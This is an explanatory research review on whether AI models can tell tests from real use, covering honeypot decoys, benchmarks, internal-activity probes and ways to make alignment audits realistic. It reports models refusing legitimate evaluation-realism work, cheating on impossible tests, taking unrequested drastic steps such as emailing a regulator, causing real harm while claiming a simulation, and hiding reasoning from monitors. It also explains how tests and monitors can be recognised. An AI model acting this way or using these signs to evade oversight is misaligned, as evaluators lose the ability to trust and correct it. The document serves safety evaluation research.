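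On average, the agents recognised 24% of the decoys run by language models. They recognised scripted decoys far more often and left them sooner, after about 31 requests compared with 79 for the language-model decoys. Every language-model decoy was still called a decoy more often than the real applications were, so none was fully indistinguishable from a real application.

Gemini CLI, the most suspicious agent, called the decoys honeypots 33% of the time in one experiment, but it also called 26% of the real applications honeypots. The gap between a distinguisher's hit rate and its false-alarm rate can't exceed the total variation distance (TV), so, ignoring sampling error, these figures show only that TV was at least 0.07.

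Vero and colleagues also tested several ways of building the decoys, all against Gemini CLI. For one of them, they adapted Trapster, a public honeypot framework.

| Decoy | Recognised | Functional tests passed | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38% | 97% | 2.5 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash with stored replies | 59% | 81% | 2.5 s |
| DiffusionGemma | 50% | 89% | 0.6 s |
| DiffusionGemma with stored replies | 79% | 81% | 0.2 s |
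| Trapster with a language model | 99% | 11% | 0.5 s |
| Trapster with fixed rules | 97% | 6% | under 0.01 s |

The functional tests check whether the imitation handles ordinary requests as the application should. Trapster fails nearly all of them, partly because it gives its language model only the address of each request, not its content. The agents had the application's full specification, so they could see that the imitation did not work as described. Using a language model made almost no difference to how often Gemini CLI recognised Trapster as a decoy.

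Among decoys that mostly worked, Vero and colleagues found no clear relation between the recognition rate and either functional accuracy or delay across the five models in the main experiment. Yet the agents often gave slow replies as their reason for suspicion. The reason an agent states may not be what drove its judgement, and the same caution applies to a model's remark that "this is a test".

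Agents recognised decoys more often when the decoys had a second task. When the researchers instructed the decoys to convince attackers that the application was secure, the agents stayed longer, sending an average of 102 requests instead of 79, but the recognition rate rose from 24% to 45%. The time an agent spends in a decoy is therefore a poor measure of the decoy's realism. When the decoys tried to slip instructions to the attacking agent, recognition rose to 50%, and the decoys sometimes did the same in response to harmless test requests.

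No attack on these decoys could succeed because nothing lay behind them, but a well-secured real application would also have resisted attack. A decoy that can't function is more likely to pass as real if its failures have an ordinary explanation.

### Agents that know what to look for

The agents in *Honeyval* knew only that a honeypot was possible. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher recognition rate for an agent given specific hints, 97%, compared with 19% without them. The figures come from *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), in which an attacking agent ran on three open-weight language models of about 30 billion parameters. The targets included three widely used open-source honeypots, one imitating a login server and two imitating industrial equipment.

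Both versions of the agent used the same tools on the same targets and had to label each service as real, a honeypot or absent. In the hinted version, the prompt also explained which known signs of a honeypot appeared in the results and how to classify a service from them. The raw evidence appeared at almost the same rate in both versions.

| | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Login honeypot recognised | 68% | 98% |
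| Industrial honeypots recognised | 11% | 97% |
| All honeypots recognised | 19% | 97% |
| Real login server called a honeypot | 4.9% | 0.7% |

The decoys were the same in both conditions, so they differed from the real ones by the same amount. The hints changed only how much of that difference the agent used. For the login server, the hit and false-alarm rates imply a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.63 without hints and at least 0.97 with them. The 0.97 bound applies to both conditions, so testing only the unhinted agent would have badly underestimated the distance.

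The overall rate of 19% also combines very different results. Without hints, the model Gemma recognised the login honeypot in all 48 runs and the industrial honeypots in none of 288. Cordeiro and colleagues attribute such differences to training data, which covers ordinary login servers much better than industrial protocols. If they are right, training can help a model in the same way a hint does, and a later model given the same prompt may recognise a decoy that goes unrecognised today.

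The 97% figure also calls for some caution. The agent had been told which signs identify these particular honeypots, so the experiment measured how well a model applies signs it has been given. It might have recognized unfamiliar decoys less often. About six in seven of the decoys imitated industrial equipment, and the researchers had no real industrial equipment for comparison, so an agent that called every industrial service a honeypot would have scored 100% on that part. Only the login result shows that hints improved recognition without adding false alarms, and that test included only one real server.

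A low recognition rate without hints also does not mean that agents need them. Gemini CLI recognised 97% to 99% of the Trapster decoys when told only that honeypots were possible, although its many false alarms make that figure less impressive. Hints probably matter most when the decoy is fairly good or the subject is obscure.

The agent didn't always avoid honeypots it recognised. When Cordeiro and colleagues told it that honeypots were present and asked for its next step, it still proposed attacking 21% of the services it had called honeypots in the hinted version, and 27% in the other. They also showed that an agent can disable a recognised honeypot or make it give out false information, which can leave the defender worse off than if the intruder had ignored it. They reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

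### When everyone can read the design

Anyone can download the honeypots in *Rouxii* and study them. Many administrators leave the default settings unchanged, so thousands of copies share the same peculiarities. The survey by Bridges and colleagues reports that Morishita and colleagues wrote 20 signatures for default replies and used them to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. Maintainers can remove a giveaway once somebody publishes it, but only administrators who update their honeypots will benefit. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a scan of 7,605 honeypots in which 27% had not been updated for at least 31 months.

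Decoys that closely match the real distribution work even when their design is public. The flatness theorem shows this for honeywords, against a thief who knows the generator. Open-source honeypots don't match the real distribution, because they have some fixed features that almost no real system shares. Changing the defaults helps, and the survey describes work in which this made one honeypot significantly harder to recognize. But an administrator who doesn't know what real systems look like may only make the honeypot unusual in a different way.

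Pasquini and colleagues avoid part of this problem by building decoys on real, working services, much as DeepMind uses real code to test a model's own conduct. An agent that wants the credentials inside has to complete steps that look like normal office procedure, such as writing a change request. The defenders use its answers to identify the language model behind the attack. On two of the decoys, they picked the right model from 15 candidates at least 90% of the time.

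The decoy's code is also public, so an attacker who has read it can tell an agent to give a false name. In a test with six models, this cut the accuracy of identification by declared name from 95% to 8%. The agent still had to write something to get in, and the accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%.

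## How well language models tell tests from real use

The agents that attacked fake servers knew that some of their targets might be honeypots. A model in an alignment test usually gets no such warning, and its developers can't directly observe whether it suspects a test. They can ask it, count how often it mentions being tested without prompting, or look for a signal in its internal activity. These methods often produce very different results for the same model.

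### Asking the model to classify transcripts

In 2025 Needham and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some of tests and some of real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Li and colleagues report that the nine leading models in the study reached an AUROC (the chance that a model rates a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real interaction) of up to 0.83. On transcripts of AI agents at work, the best result was 0.95. By the limit given earlier, the total variation distance (TV) between the benchmark's agentic tests and its real agentic sessions is therefore at least 0.68.

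Later papers report different human scores on the same benchmark. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives about 0.92, while *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.819. The lower figure may cover only chats, since Nayan and colleagues used only that part of the benchmark.

*EvalDetectBench*, which Li and colleagues released in September 2026, updates the method. It has 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The tests include benchmarks that developers cite in their system cards, the reports they publish when they release a model. The real-use transcripts are mostly coding sessions and chats that users shared publicly.

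A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the interaction came from a benchmark or from a live product. The transcript's score is the share of answers that indicate a test. Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions. Li and colleagues chose the best set for each model from a pool of twenty questions, because a fixed set could lower a model's AUROC by as much as 0.08.

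All twelve models scored above 0.75 across 13 benchmarks, and each company's newest model scored highest among its own. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's models, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's, while four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The newest models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are several releases old, so today's best models may well score higher.

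### What a high score can reflect

A high AUROC shows that the tests differ from the real interactions, but they may differ in the kind of work they contain rather than in how realistic they look. In *EvalDetectBench*, chats make up 76% of the tests but only 56% of the real transcripts. Someone who knew only whether a transcript was a chat or an agentic session could therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.60.

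Many of the tests are short question-and-answer items. A model that can recognise a standard exam question may not recognise a simulated job at an AI company. To find out, researchers would have to test whether it can tell simulated and real versions of the same job apart.

Nayan and colleagues tried to separate a prompt's purpose from its layout. They first tested 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 chat transcripts from the 2025 benchmark. Of the models, 24 did better than chance at telling tests from real use, and the best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714. The researchers then switched to prompts from Devbunova's study, in which some real requests are laid out like exam questions and some test items read like casual chat.

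On the new prompts, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. These two models had been classifying by layout, labeling almost anything that looked like a benchmark question as a test. Some of the drop may instead be because a single prompt contains fewer clues than a whole conversation. Larger models may also rely less on layout.

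The score can also depend on which model took part in the conversation. Li and colleagues gathered real coding conversations from six models and had the same six models judge them all. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. On a scale from 0 to 1, those conversations scored an average of 0.155 lower than the others. The choice of model in the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

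A benchmark's tests usually come from the model under study, while its real conversations may come from other models, so part of what looks like evaluation awareness may be a response to another model's writing style. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with new ones from the judge didn't remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same family of models, but these may not exist before a model's release. They also devised a partial correction, which the AUROCs above do not include.

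The wording of the question can reverse the answer. GPT-5.4 classified transcripts from two benchmarks built on realistic work, one of software repairs and one of professional tasks. It labeled 0% to 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interactions, but more than 89% when asked about their origin. Both answers are reasonable, since the tasks are practical and the transcripts came from benchmarks. But the origin is what matters when a model has to judge whether its actions will have real consequences.

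### Real interactions that models call tests

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks transcripts, so a model can have a high AUROC while calling many real interactions tests. In the experiment with six judges, real coding conversations got an average score of about 0.5, meaning that about half of the judges' answers called them tests. On a subset of the benchmarks, three leading models gave tests an average score above 0.83. The two experiments used different questions and judges, but the figures suggest that models can rank tests above real work and still often mistake real work for tests.

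These mistakes can matter outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs during the July 2026 incident. When Järviniemi and colleagues re-created the incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

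Asking a model whether a transcript is a test may cause some false alarms, because the question suggests a possibility the model might not have considered. Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly to limit this problem. AUROC depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, so it doesn't change if asking makes them all seem more test-like by the same amount. This protection fails if the question affects some transcripts more than others, for instance by raising suspicion about ambiguous real conversations but not about obvious tests.

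An experiment by Nayan and colleagues suggests that such effects are uneven. When they added a statement about being tested to the models' instructions, AUROC fell for 21 of 35 models, by up to about 0.10, and rose for the other 14, by up to about 0.08. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, but a uniform effect would have left AUROC unchanged.

Li and colleagues treat the prompted result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes the model answers honestly, but a model could give wrong answers on purpose to seem unaware. Li and colleagues say neither they nor earlier researchers have tested for this.

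### Remarks about being tested

Developers also count how often a model mentions being tested when nobody has asked. This avoids leading questions and captures what the model considers during a task, but it misses any thoughts the model doesn't write down.

The rate of these remarks varies widely. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of scheming runs. Models that do not write out their reasoning before answering made such remarks less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour did not clearly suggest that they were unaware of being evaluated. Training can also change the rate. Anthropic reported that it rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

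A test can be hard to use when the model often mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment for this reason.

A model that comments more often on being tested is not necessarily more aware of it. According to an online summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently, and found no large change in how it reasoned about tests.

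In one test in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, the highest recent figure. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

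The 96% does not show how well Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use, because it covers only tests and counts every case where the model considered a possibility, whatever it concluded. We also need to know how often the model considers the same possibility during real work. If it never does, the remark alone separates this test from real use almost perfectly, and TV is at least 0.96. If it does so in 90% of real interactions, the two rates show only that TV is at least 0.06, and the remark is weak evidence that the model is in a test.

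A low rate of remarks is also inconclusive. The UK AISI figures for Claude Opus 4.6 cited earlier show that a model can identify most tests correctly and almost never mention it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares remarks made in tests with those made in deployment traffic, also warns that a model that says nothing may still be aware it is being tested.

UK AISI's December results make it even harder to tell whether a model has noticed a test when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Noticing signs of a test presumably requires much less reasoning, so a capable model could do it without writing anything about it.

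Recent models are also better at keeping particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网 notes, the tests used explicit instructions, and UK AISI gave no figure for ordinary use. OpenAI similarly found that its own agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the UK AISI post, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

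### A signal in the model's internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain information that its writing leaves out. At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give one score. If researchers choose the weights well, the score shows whether the model's activity is more like its activity during a test or during real use. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give outsiders.

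In August 2026, Heidari and colleagues built probes for six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They wrote sixteen pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in the model's activity between the two as the probe's weights. They then used the probes to score 100 prompts from real chats and 100 from MASK, an honesty benchmark. For every model, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer.

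The other layers were often much less informative. In the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, so the probe tended to rank the prompts backwards. In Nemotron, AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that. Anyone using such a probe as a monitor would have to know in advance which layer to read.

Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the models mentioned being tested. They collected 3,000 answers to MASK prompts from each model and had GPT-5.4 rate them for signs of awareness. The share of answers with any sign, however weak, ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron to 6.1% for the larger Olmo model.

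Models were hardly more likely to mention a test when the probe scored a prompt as more test-like. The correlation was below 0.19 for all six models, and for four of them it was no better than a probe with random weights could achieve. But every prompt in this comparison was a test and models rarely mentioned it, so the experiment could hardly have found a strong correlation. When the researchers pushed four models' activity in the test-like direction, the average awareness rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a three-point scale. The signal can therefore influence what a model writes, even though it was a poor predictor of when the model would mention a test.

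Probes can also respond to a prompt's layout rather than its purpose. Devbunova trained one in the usual way on Llama 3.1 8B, using benchmark questions as tests and ordinary chat prompts as real use. When she rewrote real prompts in the layout of benchmark questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every test item worded as conversation. Rewriting real prompts in a formal academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect.

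Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout. It labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten real prompts as tests and identified all the conversational test items. This suggests the model's activity contains information about purpose as well as layout. However, all the real prompts came from one collection of chats and all the test items from other datasets, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collection. Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, which is a serious gap in a tool for detecting whether a model recognises safety tests.

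Nayan and colleagues found that a model's answers can understate the information it has internally about whether a prompt is a test. After they rewrote test prompts, some models' own classifications fell below chance, but probes of internal activations still had an AUROC above 0.98. Only one of the 15 correlations between the study's measures of awareness was statistically significant, so a low score on one measure is weak evidence that a model would score low on another.

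Anthropic's system cards now report both what models say about being tested and internal signs that they recognise tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that it appeared largely able, internally, to distinguish tests from real use. Mythos 5 also showed significant rates of awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites studies, all conducted in English, in which such awareness had only small effects on behaviour.

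The Mythos 5.2 card also tries to measure awareness of being tested that affects what the model does. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped a specific choice. The table lists these results with two others that are easily confused with them. The Mythos Preview figure comes from *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's assessment.

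| Model | What the evaluators counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Audit transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Audit transcripts in which awareness seemed to shape a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | UK AISI test cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

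The four audit figures that use the same definition show a modest rise. The 43% leaves out cases where Mythos 5.2 recognised a test and carried on as normal, because those score 5 or less, so the true recognition rate could be much higher. cheema criticises Anthropic for unclear wording and incomplete results, and for not saying whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Like the 96%, all these figures come only from tests. Without the same measurement on real use, nobody can tell how often the model mistakes real work for a test.

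### Whether larger models are better at it

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models recognise tests more easily. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used probes to measure this awareness in 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They found that it grew with size according to a power law, so each doubling in size multiplied measured awareness by the same factor. If this trend continues, the problem will get worse as developers build bigger models.

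Later evidence is less consistent. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because their results were anomalous, so the relationship looks more regular than it would have with them included. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that a probe's AUROC rose and fell unevenly with size in the Qwen 2.5 family and decreased with size in Gemma 2. Probes that respond to layout could also produce a trend with model size that has little to do with recognising tests.

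When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly, larger models did better, but AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Models with two billion parameters or fewer scored near chance. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made a larger difference, raising AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. On the size trend, a model would have to be about 270 times larger to gain 0.17 from size alone. Having models reason before answering made no reliable difference.

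Heidari and colleagues saw a similar effect of training in Olmo, whose developers publish copies of the model from successive stages. The raw model's activity already differed somewhat between tests and real use, and the difference became clearer after the developers trained the model on example answers. That training also raised the share of answers with some sign of test awareness, from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger one. The larger model's share reached 6.1% after training in written reasoning.

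Outsiders can't separate the effects of size and training in commercial models. The Claude models in *EvalDetectBench* range from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much more capable Opus 4.6, and their scores rise from 0.76 to 0.89. Anthropic's stronger models were better at recognising that benchmark's tests, but the models also differ in training, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from size.

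## How test scenarios are brought closer to real use

A model can tell tests from real use only if the two differ in some way, and evaluators can try to remove the difference. Souly and colleagues distinguish environment-driven awareness, which is suspicion caused by the simulation, from task-driven awareness, which is suspicion caused by the task. For instance, a request to help retrain the model itself can cause task-driven awareness even in a flawless simulation.

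### The same jobs, real and simulated

Souly and colleagues held the task constant to measure how much the environment alone helps models recognise a simulation. They took records of their institute's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarise the task in each. They then ran the same ordinary tasks in simulation and asked models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones.

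Petri, the tool the team built on, uses a language model called the auditor to run a simulation from a short scenario. To make the auditor's simulations more lifelike, the team inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied Claude Code's tools and its way of managing long sessions.

On ordinary tasks, the simulated sessions were hard to tell from real ones. When shown one of each, the best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, identified the simulated session 62% of the time, and most of the models tested did worse than chance. By the rule for pairs given earlier, 62% implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.12 between the two sets of sessions.

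Part of that 62% may come from writing style rather than the environment. All the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but each judge saw simulated sessions that it had produced itself. Opus 4.5 could therefore have noticed a difference in style, the effect that Li and colleagues found in coding conversations.

Sonnet 4.5 found the new simulator's sabotage scenarios less test-like than standard Petri's 74% of the time, but every judge could still tell them from real sessions. The judges often explained that the work was more sensitive than the real work they had seen, so improving the environment did not remove the suspicion caused by the task itself.

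Remarks about being tested are harder to interpret in this setup because the auditor can rewind a conversation and try another approach when the model refuses or mentions a test. The last version of a conversation tends to contain fewer such remarks, partly because the auditor has discarded the versions that had them. Souly and colleagues therefore report results for the last version separately from the average over all versions.

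Two models also refused requests to help make tests more realistic. A researcher asked Sonnet 4.5, through Claude Code, to help alter transcripts so that models under test would report being in deployment. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a document explaining why the work mattered. The pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even with the document.

### Filters and real materials

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so flaws in Petri's simulations affect many published results. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter, a second model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the model under test sees it and sends implausible ones back to the auditor for rewriting. Anthropic's researchers also revised the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and locations, removing explicit mentions of a lack of oversight,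 and moving opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the conversation.

The filter has to remove signs of a fake environment without removing the temptation. Unusual authority or access to sensitive information may look suspicious, but many scenarios need one or the other to elicit the behaviour under study. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary between suspicious details and necessary ones is not always clear, and that the filter sometimes intervenes too much or too little.

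Anthropic measured realism by how often models said they were being tested. For Claude models, the median relative drop in these remarks was 37.2% with the filter alone, 21.7% with the revised scenarios alone and 47.3% with both. Anthropic had no concrete evidence of how much unspoken awareness of being tested had fallen.

The changes also led several models to take less initiative in the revised tests. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave amid the mundane content. A model that overlooks such an opportunity produces much the same transcript as one that notices it and behaves well, so evaluators who make these opportunities subtler need another way to check that the model saw them.

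*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism without relying on what the model said during the test. A judge model compares a test transcript with a real one and picks the more realistic of the two. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test transcript. The rate is 50% if the judge can't tell them apart and 0% if it always picks the real one.

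Researchers gave the Petri auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to use instead of inventing its own. The scenarios asked Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug without changing the tests, but no honest fix could pass one of those tests. Across 50 audits, a judge comparing audits with real sessions picked the audit as more realistic 4.6% of the time for standard Petri and 32.8% of the time with the library. The library also did better than the realism filter. These results imply a total variation distance from real sessions of at least 0.45 for the standard audits and at least 0.17 for those that used the library.

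The judge's reasoning shows that real materials improved the tests by making them seem "too clean" much less often. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a complicated codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of. Kissane and colleagues also tried this approach in chat, giving the auditor examples of real messages from users in unusual or vulnerable situations, but its own messages became little more convincing.

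Kissane and colleagues also asked the judge to find one test among many real transcripts, which is close to the thief's task with a list of sweetwords. The judge sometimes seemed to choose the odd one out, for instance when the test was much longer than the chats around it. They dropped the method partly for this reason and partly because reading many long transcripts at once was expensive. A small, narrow sample of real use can make a test look easier to recognise than it would be among everything a model does in deployment.

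Greater realism made no significant difference to how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible test, but it may matter for newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a honeypot's prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Claude Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. peralice calls these results, from a couple of days' work on one obvious cue, very tentative. Still, a recognisable test could have misled evaluators far more about Fable 5.2's behaviour than about Fable 5.1's.

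### Spending more computation on each message

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes critique refinement, a method that uses the model being tested (the target) to make its own test more realistic. The auditor drafts four versions of each message or tool result. A separate copy of the target explains what makes each draft look like a test, and the auditor revises it. After each of two rounds of revision, a copy of the target picks the more convincing version. The four remaining versions are then compared in pairs, and the winner goes into the conversation.

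The table gives realism win rates across about 150 scenarios. Each model judged audits of itself against the same 20 real chats from WildChat, a public collection.

| Model tested | Standard Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Win rates rose for all four models, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still identify at least 93% of the improved audits. To check whether the extra computation would have helped as much if used differently, Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the standard auditor a similar amount, letting it continue for 235 turns instead of 30 and explore several versions of each conversation. On Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic version had a win rate of 18%, against 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. But the longer audits found more concerning behaviour,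 so evaluators who are less worried about models recognising the audit might prefer them.

Models' remarks about being tested fell much faster than their ability to recognise a test. In a related experiment with eleven rounds of revision, Opus 4.7's average score for such remarks dropped from 19% of the scale to under 1%. The realism win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, so the model still picked out the audit in 89% of pairs. Evaluators who looked only at the remarks would have thought the problem was almost solved.

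Some of the added realism comes from audits drifting away from the purpose of the test, since a message about nothing in particular is easier to make realistic than one that creates a difficult choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the audits' adherence to their original scenarios fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and by less for the other models. GPT-5.5's critiques took the scenario's goal into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's. But win rates also rose in the scenarios where the auditor stayed on topic, so drift doesn't explain all of the improvement.

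More realistic audits also led to different misbehaviour. Under standard Petri, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing and couldn't reach a human. The realistic audits never created that combination of circumstances, and GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, though it had refused the blunt versions. Comparing scores before and after a realism improvement therefore doesn't isolate the effect of awareness, because the model is also responding to a different situation.

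For coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the target inside real developer software, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, and intercepted its requests. This method, which they call DISH, uses the software's genuine system prompt and tool definitions, but the auditor still invents what the tools return. The win rate rose from 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% on Opus 4.8. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest win rate on every model, though it was only 9% for GPT-5.5.

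### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can start with a real conversation instead of trying to make an invented one more realistic. This is the closest AI testing comes to generating honeywords (decoy passwords) with the user's own password manager, so that the decoys and the real password come from the same source.

Ahlqvist and colleagues describe one version, LURE (live-usage replay evaluations), by Igor Ivanov and David Africa. LURE replays a real AI agent session and adds a test prompt at the end. The resulting tests approach the realism of genuine conversations. Everything before the test prompt is authentic, so the model has much less fake material to notice. Evaluators still have to write the test prompt themselves and make it fit the session.

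Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, test an unreleased model on ChatGPT conversations that users had with an earlier model. They remove identifying information and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, but add nothing to it. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and another model checks that reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

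They measured awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2. One copy of the model classified each transcript as a test or real use. Two monitors searched the original model's reasoning, one for statements that it was in an alignment test and the other for "metagaming", or reasoning about how its overseers would judge it.

| Measure | Real use | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
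| Reasoning says it is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 61.9% to 76.0% |

The two signals in the model's reasoning were roughly 100 to 1,000 times more common in the alignment tests than in real use. In simulated deployment, the rates of these signals and the rate at which the classifier labeled conversations as tests were all within 2.6 times the rates in real use. This means the classifier labeled at most about 14% of the simulated conversations as tests. It had identified nearly all the traditional tests, mostly from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

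The classifier's results imply a total variation (TV) distance of at least 0.93 between the traditional tests and real use. For simulated deployment, the lower bound is at most 0.09, but the true distance could be larger. The comparison also used the easiest case for the simulation, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations partly written by an older model, and it might notice the difference in style.

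### Checking a simulation against what happens later

Unlike most tests, simulated deployment makes predictions that can be checked against real use. Williams and colleagues used it to predict how often a new model would misbehave, then measured the actual rates after its release. Where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts.

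The simulation's estimates of the exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

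Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, not to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the software, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A technical difference can change what the model does without revealing the simulation, so a simulation can predict behaviour badly even if the model shows few signs of recognising it.

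In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents behaved in OpenAI's safety tests with how they behaved when making comparable decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective or an incorrect one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. How informative a test is may therefore depend less on whether a model suspects it is being tested than on whether it guesses the test's purpose wrongly.

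### Simulating the tools as well

A model can write a chat reply without using outside systems, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Evaluators can't let an unreleased model repeat a real session on live systems, because it might cause the harm they are testing for. They also can't always reconstruct the state those systems were in during the original session.

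Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses, using roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the codebase from the same moment, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. If the new model ran a command that the old model had also run, the simulator could return the recorded result. If the command was new but needed only local files, the simulator could run it in the copied codebase.

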